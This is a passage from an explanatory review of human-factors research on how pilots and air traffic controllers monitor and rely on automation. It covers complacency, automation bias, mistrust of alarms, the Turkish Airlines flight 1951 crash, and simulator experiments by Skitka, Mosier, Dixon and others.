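Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency through attention. A person with several tasks cannot attend fully to all of them. A manual task gets worse as soon as the person neglects it, but an automated task usually carries on well without attention. The person therefore shifts attention to the manual tasks, which is often sensible, especially if the automation is good.

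Reliable performance then reinforces the habit. Suppose a controller usually looks over the traffic before accepting a conflict tool's suggestion, but skips this during a busy spell. The suggestion turns out to be fine and the controller gains several seconds for other work, which makes the next check a little easier to skip. If the tool is wrong once in a thousand suggestions, the controller will probably skip hundreds of checks before accepting a wrong one. Even then the controller may not notice the mistake, because noticing it depends on the check that was skipped.

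Workload, as well as trust, affects how much attention people give to checking automation. This may be why some busy operators rely on automation they distrust. Taking away some of their other work will do more good than lecturing them on the system's faults.

The attentional account also explains why a better screen layout may not solve the problem. Two of the studies that Merritt and colleagues describe moved the automated monitoring task to the centre of the display, where participants were already looking. Participants still missed the failures, because their attention was on the manual task.

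Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a similar effect with advice. Some people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not looked at every reading that would have exposed it. Others had called up readings that contradicted the diagnosis but apparently had not taken them in, though eye tracking would count them as having checked.

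Measures of where people look, or which windows they open, can overstate how much they check, because people can glance at a word without registering it. The airline pilots' habit of reading modes aloud may help, because it is harder to say a word without registering it when a colleague is listening for it.

### Measuring checks, and training with failures

To show that someone checked too little, a researcher needs to know what a full check would have been. A research group in Berlin met this requirement by using a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Each type of fault had a known set of readings that a person would need to confirm the diagnosis, so the researchers could count how many of these each participant looked at before acting.

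In one experiment, the 24 participants generally looked at too few of the readings. Towards the end, the aid gave a false diagnosis. Those who acted on it tended to be the ones who had checked least, but not everyone who checked too little made this error.

Half of the participants had seen the aid fail during training, while the others had only been told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked significantly more readings afterwards, though still not always enough. The experiment suggests that the warning in most manuals that "this system can make mistakes" is a poor substitute for experiencing failures in a simulator.

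The kind of failure people experience in training also affects what they check later. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, ran a similar experiment, also with 24 people, but the failures in training were missed alarms, where the aid gave no warning that something had broken. Participants who had experienced these later watched more closely for faults that the alarm might miss, and they overlooked fewer of them. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and they were just as likely to act on a wrong one.

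People learned to doubt the particular function that had failed. That is reasonable, since an alarm and a diagnosis may fail for unrelated reasons, but it means one dramatic failure in training will not produce general vigilance. Instructors have to show controllers each kind of failure they want them to check for, such as a bad suggestion from a conflict tool or a conflict the tool has missed.

Each experiment had 24 participants, so the size of these benefits is uncertain. It is also unclear how long they would last in service. A crew might see a system fail once in the simulator and then fly with it for a year without trouble. If people gradually pay less attention to a system that performs reliably, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, those flights will tend to reverse the benefit of having seen it fail.

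### A questionnaire for complacent people

Another approach is to identify people who are prone to complacency before they start work. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire for this in 1993, the complacency-potential rating scale. Merritt and colleagues describe its weaknesses. It asks mainly whether people think automation is trustworthy, with statements such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Some items mention technology that few people still use, such as video recorders. The original analysis sorted the items into four groups using only 139 respondents, and later researchers often ignored the groups and added all the items into one score.

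Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items and tested them on 475 people recruited online. The items formed two scales, one about using automation to ease a heavy workload and one about the need to monitor it. The researchers also described high-workload situations with different levels of risk and asked people how often they would check the automation in each. Only the monitoring scale predicted the answers. People with more favourable attitudes to monitoring reported less complacency, with a correlation of −0.42, and the scale improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the older questionnaire and the other traits measured.

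A correlation of that size accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people supplied both sets of answers in a single online survey. Someone who agrees that automation needs watching will naturally say that they would watch it. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking or another record of actual monitoring would be stronger evidence. Their results are a reason to try the scale in a simulator, but they would not justify using it to select pilots.

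### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers used the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone watching several instruments, even if they divide their time in the best possible way, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears, so a missed fault does not prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers must first work out the best rate of checking and then show that the person checked less often than that.

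An example with invented numbers shows how to work out the best rate of checking. On a common scale, the time and effort of checking one output count as 2, and the harm from acting on a wrong output counts as 1,000. If p is the chance that an output is wrong, the expected harm from not checking it is 1,000 × p. A check that always finds the error is worthwhile when this exceeds 2, or when more than one output in 500 is wrong.

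| Wrong outputs | Expected loss without a check | Net gain from a perfect check | Net gain from a check that finds 60% of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in 500 | 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | −1 | −1.4 |

An operator who does not check is complacent if one output in 200 is wrong. But if only one in 1,000 is wrong, the best policy is never to check, even though an operator who follows it will miss every error. An investigator looking into one of those errors would find a wrong output, an operator who had not checked it, and a loss of 1,000 units, just as if the operator had been complacent.

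Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on the loss an error could cause and on what the person gives up by checking. If an error could destroy an aircraft, a loss of 1,000 units is far too low. With a loss of a million, a perfect check is worthwhile even when only one output in 400,000 is wrong, since the expected loss from not checking is then 2.5 units. What the person gives up is mostly the value of whatever else they would have done with the time, so it is greater when they are busy. A controller might be right to check a suggestion at a quiet moment and right to accept the same suggestion unchecked when two other aircraft urgently need instructions.

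The example also assumes that everyone knows the error rate. Someone who never checks has no good way to notice that a system has got worse, and occasional checks help little. Suppose the error rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200 and the person checks one output in 20. On average, they will go through 4,000 outputs before a check finds an error. By then the system will have made about 20 errors, of which about 19 will have gone unchecked. Unless errors have noticeable consequences, an individual cannot track how often a system fails when failures are rare, but an organisation that pools records from all its users has a better chance.

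Monitoring a gauge is a different problem because the person chooses how often to look, not whether to check a particular output. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a way to assign a penalty to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. According to the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. A small calculation shows how this result and the table can both be right, though they seem to conflict.

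Suppose a fault stays visible for 10 seconds and then counts as missed. Looking every 10 seconds catches every fault, so looking more often gains nothing. Looking every 20 seconds catches half. Each look covers 10 seconds' worth of possible faults. If the automation lets one fault through every 1,000 seconds, a look has a 1% chance of catching one and is worth 10 units on the costs above. If it lets one through every 2,500 seconds, a look is worth 4 units. Both values exceed the 2 units a look costs, so the person should look every 10 seconds in either case, even though one system is two and a half times as reliable as the other. The best policy changes only when faults become rarer than one every 5,000 seconds, and it then switches directly to not looking at all.

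By the model's measure, people in an earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less well. This is the kind of comparison that Moray and Inagaki asked for, and it supports the claim that constant reliability makes people check too little. Such a comparison is much harder to make in an operations room, where nobody has agreed how to weigh a missed conflict against a few seconds of a controller's time.

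### Whether the word explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made the more basic criticism that automation-induced complacency is a folk model, a common-sense explanation that sounds scientific. It was their main example, and they gave three reasons for distrusting it. It replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into specific things that a researcher can measure. No observation could show it to be false. People also readily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover.

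An investigator who says a crew missed a warning light because they were complacent is reasoning in a circle if the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the light. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers should spend less effort inferring states of mind and more describing what people do.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, replied that a large body of experiments supports the concepts in their title. Researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and can model them on a computer. The concepts are also distinct from performance, so a person can have good situation awareness (an accurate grasp of what is going on) and still perform badly. Predictions follow from the concepts, so experiments can prove them wrong.

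This defends those three concepts well, but complacency is not among them. The best defence of complacency may be the kind of measurement that the Berlin group made. They counted the readings people looked at and compared the count with what the task required. This comparison can show that someone is complacent before anything has gone wrong, or that someone who missed a fault had checked properly. It therefore answers the objection that nothing could count against the idea. It is also close to what Dekker and Hollnagel themselves recommended, because it describes what people do. Drnec and colleagues also tend to prefer behaviour that researchers can observe to concepts such as complacency that are hard to measure objectively.

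The attentional account partly answers the charge of relabelling because, unlike the statement "they were complacent", it predicts when people will miss more failures. It predicts more misses when manual tasks compete for attention, when the automation performs steadily, and as time goes on, and the 1993 experiment found all three effects. Dekker still objected. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), he also accused Parasuraman and Manzey's model of circularity, because it links complacency to a loss of situation awareness. He worried too that investigators and courts had begun to accuse practitioners of "losing situation awareness" as though this were an established fact about them.

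*Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a defence of the profession against a critique by de Winter and Eisma, describes the 2004 paper as "thoroughly debunked" by the 2008 reply. That is too strong a verdict on the paper's criticism of complacency. The criticism is right about explanations that infer complacency from the accident it is supposed to explain, but weaker against experiments that measure checking separately from its results. Accident investigators rarely have such measurements, so the concept is least reliable in accident investigations, where people use it most.

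### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board published the official report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009*, in 2010.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the left one gave a false reading of −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, used that reading and reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot in use relied on the right altimeter, which was working, so it kept raising the nose, trying to hold the aircraft on the descent path, and the aircraft kept losing speed.

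Several facts fit complacency. The pilots' displays showed the falling airspeed and the word "RETARD", the name of the mode that had closed the throttles. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew did not heed the loss of speed until the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of an imminent stall. By then the aircraft was only about 460 feet up. Watching airspeed during an approach is among a pilot's most basic duties, so there was a clear norm for checking it. Two other crews had met the same fault on that aircraft shortly before and landed safely, which shows that pilots could deal with it.

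Other facts point to workload. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft onto its final approach close to the runway, so it had to join the descent path from above and lose height and speed at the same time. The crew was still working through the landing checklist when they should have been monitoring a settled approach. The airline's procedures required them to abandon the landing if the aircraft was not stable by 1,000 feet, but they carried on. This was an error, but a different one from failing to check the automation. The captain was also teaching while flying. SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* notes that this was a training flight for the first officer, with a third pilot on board as an extra safeguard.

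The steep approach also hid the fault. A crew that needs to slow down expects the throttles to close, so when the fault closed them, a check would at first have shown nothing unusual. The fault became visible only once the aircraft reached its target speed and the power did not increase again, and by then the crew were busy with the checklist.

The aircraft's design made matters worse, because one bad sensor could close the throttles even when a good one was available. The pilots knew that the left altimeter was faulty, because it had set off false landing gear warnings earlier in the approach, but they had no indication that the autothrottle depended on it. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, Dekker (2009) called the accident an automation surprise. He argued that manuals and training had given pilots a faulty picture of how the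 systems were connected. A crew using the right-hand autopilot could reasonably suppose that a fault on the left did not matter. He found no evidence of a breakdown in teamwork, and judged that the airline's training and its pilots' adherence to procedures at least met the industry standard.

The crew's behaviour seems to meet all three parts of the definition of complacency. They were monitoring an automated system, none of them acted on the airspeed when the norm required it, and the aircraft stalled. But nobody recorded where the pilots were looking, so they may have stopped checking the airspeed or glanced at it without taking it in. That all three missed it suggests a shared cause, such as the rushed approach or a common misunderstanding of the autothrottle, more than individual carelessness. The attentional account, in which busy people neglect a system that normally works, fits the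 accident well and does not single out the crew's attitude as the thing to correct.

The choice of explanation affects what people do next. After the accident, Boeing sent a bulletin to 737 operators. Dekker objected to advice that told crews "to mistrust their machine and to stare harder at it" while leaving a single point of failure in the aircraft. Pilots should watch their airspeed, but the 1993 experiment gives little reason to expect that busy people will reliably catch a rare failure because someone has told them to. If the autothrottle had compared both altimeters before closing the throttles, the crew would not have had to catch this failure themselves.

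## Automation bias: letting advice replace other evidence

Automation bias is letting a system's advice settle a question that other evidence should have settled. It differs from complacency, which concerns how often a person checks the system. A pilot can check as often as the system's failures warrant and still show automation bias.

Two invented flights show how complacency differs from automation bias. On one, the autopilot is holding the aircraft level, and a captain who should glance at the altimeter every few minutes does paperwork for half an hour instead. The captain is complacent, but the autopilot has recommended nothing, so no advice could have biased a decision. On the other flight, an assistant proposes a diversion airport. The captain checks the weather and fuel pages, as the procedure requires, and sees that the crosswind at that airport is close to the aircraft's limit, while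 an equally near airport is calm. The captain gives these results no weight and chooses the proposed airport because the assistant named it.

The two problems often occur together, as when someone accepts a recommendation without looking at anything else. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both in terms of attention, and Drnec and colleagues adopt the same view. On this account, the second captain looked at the weather page but gave it too little attention for the crosswind to affect the choice.

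Some writers use "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, applies it to people who rely too much on AI systems, with harms ranging from false legal accusations to death. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, use it only for people who favour automated information over human expertise even when the two conflict and the automation is wrong. The narrower meaning is more useful here, because a pilot who never looks at a gauge probably needs different help from one who looks and overrules it.

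Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the system did not point it out. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. A commission error suggests bias only if the pilot had other evidence that would have exposed the mistake, so experiments on automation bias have to provide such evidence.

### A false engine fire

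*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a simulator study of airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. At some points the automation failed without warning, and pilots could discover the problem only from other instruments. They often missed these failures, which the study counted as omission errors.

The researchers tested for commission errors with a false message reporting an engine fire. They had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine in response to the message, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

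When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember expected signs of fire that had not been present. They may have misperceived the situation at the time, or their memories may have changed later to fit what they had done. The study does not show which happened, but either would mislead an investigator who asked a crew what they had checked, because an honest pilot could report a confirming sign that never appeared.

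Lack of experience cannot explain these errors, but the simulator may have made them more likely. Pilots expect emergencies in simulators, so a fire message is more believable there than on an ordinary flight, and shutting down a simulated engine endangers nobody.

### Students with and without an aid

The pilots might have missed some of the failures even without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by comparing people with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results.

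Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle aligned with a symbol for their own aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one of two buttons each time they passed a waypoint on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. If three gauges did so at once, they were supposed to press a reset button. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

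Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and named the button to press. The experimenters told them that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
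| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is the unaided group's total minus its other scores. On the six unannounced events, Skitka counted any button press as correct because it showed the student had noticed something. This made it easier to score well in the second row than in the first, but the same rule applied to both groups.

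Both groups had the same gauges and faced the same six unannounced events, but those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 and those without it missed 0.18. The aid must have caused most of the aided group's misses. Students made even more commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, the group with the aid gave five more correct responses than the group without it. The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses when the aid was right and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. According to the paper's summary, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of those 12 events.

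The aided students underestimated the aid, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed its bad instructions. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. When the aid contradicted the gauges, they still followed it about two times in three, even though they knew the gauges were always right.

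### Accountability and a second crew member

Mosier and colleagues tested whether making their pilots answerable for their decisions would reduce overreliance on the aid, but it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did make fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. Feeling responsible may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as responsible. The study therefore provides little evidence that an airline could reduce errors by announcing that it will hold crews accountable.

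Airliners also have two pilots, and the second might catch what the first misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 single-person crews for four flights with the same sort of aid. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs did no better than the single students on either kind of error. Across all the crews, the average was 1.85 out of six possible omission errors and 3.25 out of six possible commission errors.

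An omission rate of 1.85 in six is about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss only about 10% of them, and a pair would make about 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. A study with 48 crews of each kind should have detected a difference that large, although it could have overlooked a small benefit. The two members of a crew evidently did not miss events independently. They shared one screen and one aid, and neither had a reason to look when the aid gave no prompt.

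The multiplication problems probably made the second person less helpful, but real co-pilots have other work too. Skitka also cites a companion NASA simulator study in which two-pilot crews still showed automation bias. That study had no single-pilot group, so it does not show whether a second pilot reduces the bias.

The same experiment with students tested three forms of training. Some crews learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they must. A third group were told to verify and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

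| Training | Average commission errors out of six |
| --- | --- |
| Can verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

The explanation reliably reduced the number of wrong instructions that crews followed, but crews who received it still followed more than two of the six. The order to verify and the word on the screen had no reliable effect. None of the measures reduced omission errors. A trained person can question a wrong instruction but gets no such cue when the aid misses an event.

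### What produces the errors

Several mechanisms could make people follow an aid against better evidence, and no single remedy would address them all. The simplest is that following the aid saves effort. Drnec and colleagues suggest that people tend to choose the option that takes the least thought, and accepting a prompt is easier than finding and reading the right gauge. However, the aided students did not rate their task as easier than the others did, or report less effort. They also tracked the moving circle no better, so they do not seem to have put much of the saved effort into flying. Saving effort could still be a cause, because each skipped glance saves very little and a rating of the whole session may be too coarse to show it.

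People might instead treat the computer as a higher authority than a gauge. If so, they would favor the computer even when they can easily see both. Skitka tested this in three studies where participants did not have to search for evidence.

In the first, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to turn off, with different information about how often the computer and the gauges were right and how far away the nearest airport was. In one version, the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

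The students showed no overall preference for the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they divided about evenly. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.01.

That average apparently combined people who leaned towards gauges with people who leaned towards computers. The most common individual scores were around −0.33 and +0.33, which correspond to following the computer in six and in 12 of the 18 choices. Skitka looked for personality traits that would predict this leaning, but found a different weak correlation in each of the three studies, as one would expect by chance when testing many traits.

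These results count against authority as a general explanation. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they act before looking for other evidence, not because they see it and discount it. But the researchers checked before the choices began that every student understood what the computer and the gauges each recommended. This ruled out both failing to look at a contrary reading and looking at it without taking it in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found signs of the second problem in their work on false diagnoses. A written scenario cannot reproduce that problem, because the student has no other task to distract them.

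The two findings are compatible. People weigh contrary evidence sensibly once they have taken it in, but under the demands of a real task they may not look at it, or may look without taking it in. Better access to the evidence helps people who haven't looked, but it may not help those who looked without taking it in, because the reading is already in front of them.

Another explanation is that people share responsibility with the aid as they would with a colleague. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. An aid might have a similar effect. In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors.

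Those correlations are substantial, but the students answered the questionnaire after the flights. A student who had spent an hour following the aid's recommendations might well say afterwards that it had taken over the responsibility. The correlations with a belief that the aid improved accuracy, 0.44 and 0.59, have the same weakness.

Skitka reports a puzzling questionnaire result, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But the report's table indicates the opposite. It lists students' estimates of how often the aid failed, and higher estimates went with fewer errors. If the table's labels are right, the result is unsurprising, since students who thought the aid failed more often were less inclined to follow it.

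Some commission errors may have little to do with computers. In the simulated flights, the aid's wrong instructions always called for some action, while the gauges usually indicated no action or a different one. A person who simply preferred acting to waiting would therefore appear to favour the aid. Skitka separated a preference for action from a preference for the computer in a study of 61 students who imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the sources were reversed. In both versions, students followed the source that called for a shutdown in about 68% of their choices. The preference for a shutdown was stronger when failing to act might release radioactivity.

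In a similar study about a car with a possible engine fault, students preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood, whichever source advised it. They had no such preference in a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping had its own risk. An engine fire is much like the reactor case, because ignoring a real fire could be catastrophic. The pilots may have responded to the false message partly because they preferred the safer mistake, and they might have reacted just as strongly to a fire bell with no computer involved.

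Lost skill could make automation bias worse. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study by Casner and others of pilots who had trained to fly by hand but spent most of their careers using high levels of automation. Their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. Their thinking skills had declined more, and they lost track of the aircraft's position and had trouble recognising and handling instrument failures. A pilot whose thinking skills have declined this way may look at the right gauge and still be unable to use it to challenge the computer's advice. Although removing the aid would end the bias, it would not restore the lost skill.

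Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors. The term suggests that the user relied too much on the system and needs retraining or a new procedure, but these remedies do not address every cause. The crew experiment partly supports this argument. Training that explained the errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so an organisation that relied on this training would leave omission errors unaddressed.

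### Whether following a usually correct aid is a bias

Following an aid that is right 94% of the time is usually sensible. People who always follow it will make a commission error every time it gives a wrong instruction, and an experimenter who looks only at those trials will record a 100% error rate. The same people would perform very well on the other trials. Regulators require pilots to follow collision-avoidance advisories in much the same way. Automation bias may be just a sensible habit that researchers examine only when it fails. Moray and Inagaki raised a similar objection to the idea of complacency.

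The 1999 figures give this argument some support. Someone who obeyed every prompt and did nothing else would have got 88 of the 100 events right. The aided students averaged 88.7, five more than the students without the aid.

Students with the aid could also wait for a prompt and then check the gauge or map, which was always right. If they had done this for every prompt and avoided all their commission errors, their average would have risen from 88.7 to about 92.6. The extra checks would have taken some attention from the joystick task. The experiment did not specify how to weigh steering against pressing the right button, so it cannot show that checking every prompt was the best policy. But the aided students steered no better than the unaided students, even though they skipped checks.

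The false fire message is harder to judge. In an example with invented numbers, 90% of such messages are true, and the five other signs never appear without a fire. If all five are absent in only one real fire in 10,000, their absence cuts the chance of a fire from 90% to about 0.1%. If they are all absent in one real fire in 20, because one damaged cable could disable several sensors, the chance is still about 31%. A pilot who thinks ignoring a real fire is 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 1%, which means leaving it running in the first case and shutting it down in the second.

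So the shutdowns alone do not prove that the pilots reasoned badly. The false memories are better evidence of bias, because a pilot who noticed that the signs were missing but shut down anyway to be safe would have no reason to remember seeing them. But memories collected afterwards are only weak evidence of what the pilots considered at the time.

A fair test would mix right and wrong advice in known proportions and record how people respond to both. Pilots who shut down the engine for a false fire message might have been unable to tell it from a true one, or might have noticed the difference and still considered a shutdown safer. Giving the same pilots a real fire, with the other signs present, would show whether those signs affected their decisions. The test also needs a comparison group without the aid, to show which errors people would have made anyway. Participants need to know how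 reliable each source is and the consequences of each kind of mistake, because otherwise nobody can say what the best decision would have been. Researchers also have to record what people looked at before they acted.

The 1999 experiment met several of these conditions. It had an unaided group, a known error rate and gauges that participants knew to be accurate. However, it did not state the consequences of errors or record where people looked, and its participants were students with about ten minutes of practice. The pilots in the 1998 study had the relevant experience, but their response to one false alarm cannot show how well they could distinguish false alarms from true ones.

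## Mistrust: rejecting advice that is right

When a pilot or controller rejects good advice, they have to find another solution, often while other work waits. Some of these rejections come from warranted doubt rather than mistrust. The hypothetical conflict tool described earlier is right in 95% of cases when both aircraft are level but in only 60% when one is climbing. A controller has good reason to doubt its suggestions about climbing aircraft, and will sometimes reject a correct one as a result. The controller would be mistrusting the tool if they doubted it just as much when both aircraft were level.

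Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, attribute disuse to too little trust in a system. Disuse can also have other causes. For example, a controller may ignore a good suggestion because it appeared after they had given the pilot an instruction.

The National Research Council describes two causes of mistrust in aviation. One is attachment to familiar methods. Many controllers at first distrusted automatic handoffs, in which software passes an aircraft from one controller's sector to the next, but accepted them once they saw how much work the handoffs saved. The other is bad experience. Early ground proximity warnings and TCAS had bugs that caused so many false alarms that pilots tended to trust the equipment less than it deserved, and might have ignored a real warning. False alarms are a particular problem with alarms for rare dangers,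 because even a very accurate one is usually wrong when it sounds.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

In the earlier base-rate example, only 99 of the invented warning system's 1,098 alarms were real, or about 9%. Better detection would hardly change this. Even if the system caught all 100 conflicts, 100 of 1,099 alarms would be real, still about 9%.

Reducing the false alarm rate helps much more, because harmless situations outnumber conflicts by 999 to one. If that rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be real. But unless the sensors or software improve, a system with fewer false alarms usually misses more conflicts, and a missed conflict may end in a collision.

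Designers can also set the alarm to warn of a more common event than a collision, such as two aircraft coming closer than the rules allow. If one situation in 100 counted as dangerous, and the hypothetical system's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, half of its alarms would be real. Part of this improvement comes from the broader definition of danger, though, because each true alarm would now signal a less serious event.

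An alarm that is right only 9% of the time is still very informative, because it raises the estimated chance of a conflict 90-fold, from 0.1%. A controller who thinks an alarm is probably false is right, but should still check it. Checking all 1,098 alarms finds 99 conflicts, or about one in every 11 checks. That is worthwhile if missing a conflict is more than about 11 times as bad as making a check, which it plainly is when lives are at stake. The National Research Council suggests telling users in advance that false alarms are inevitable when the danger is rare, so that they don't take each one as a sign of a faulty system.

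### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, participants were given alarms while they worked on another task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. The other 10% tended to respond to all of the alarms or none.

People commonly respond to about the same share of alarms as are true, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

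Matching does much more damage when most alarms are false. Someone who answered a random 9% of the invented system's alarms would answer 99, about nine of them real, and miss the other 90 conflicts. If a check counts as one unit of loss and a missed conflict as 100, the total loss is about 9,100 units, compared with 1,098 for checking every alarm and 9,900 for ignoring them all. The loss from matching at random always falls between the losses from checking everything and ignoring everything, so one of those two policies is always at least as good.

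However, a controller who could recognise the 99 real alarms and answered only those would also have a response rate of 9%. Researchers cannot tell excellent judgement from guesswork by the rate alone. They have to know which alarms the controller answered and which were real.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

The distinction between compliance with alerts and reliance on silence comes from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for carburettor ice, which can make an engine fail.

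In theory, compliance should depend on how often alerts are right, and reliance on silence on how often silence is right. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance on silence. A pilot whose ice warning often sounds when there is no ice has reason to check before acting on it, but no reason to look for ice while it is quiet.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this prediction in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; also published as a journal article in 2007). Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials the gauge left its permitted range, a failure that the student had to report by pressing a key. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. A third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth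 group's aid missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with a true alarm | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | n/a | 35% | n/a |
| Agreed with correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
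| Agreed with silence during a failure | n/a | n/a | 5% |
| Time to respond to a failure after a true alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses had the effect Meyer's analysis predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid did, but they stopped relying on it to signal every failure and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

False alarms had a wider effect. Students who received them took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, and were slower even than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. They also tracked the target poorly before any alarm had sounded, although they had no reason to doubt the aid's silence. Their average tracking error in those periods was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid missed failures and between 98 and 131 for the groups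 with a perfect aid or none. The difference from the perfect aid was statistically reliable, but the difference between the two faulty aids was not. False alarms had apparently made students watch the gauge even when the aid was silent.

Watching the gauge may have been sensible. The aid with false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students could expect to need the gauge within seconds and had reason to start reading it early. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation, but noted that these students then took more time to decide, not less. They also suggested that the frequent alarms were themselves distracting, or that people notice false alarms more than misses and so come to distrust the whole system.

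In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made false alarms and misses equally easy to notice. Sixty students judged whether a blurred picture of nine digits contained a 3. Before each picture, a red cue predicted a 3 or a green cue predicted none, and afterwards the students learned the right answer. Making the green cues less accurate did not reliably change how readily students followed the red ones. But when the red cues were 75% accurate instead of 95%, students gave no weight to the green ones, although these were right 90% of the time in both conditions. A difference in how noticeable the errors are cannot explain this. The researchers suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them unwilling to assume that all is well.

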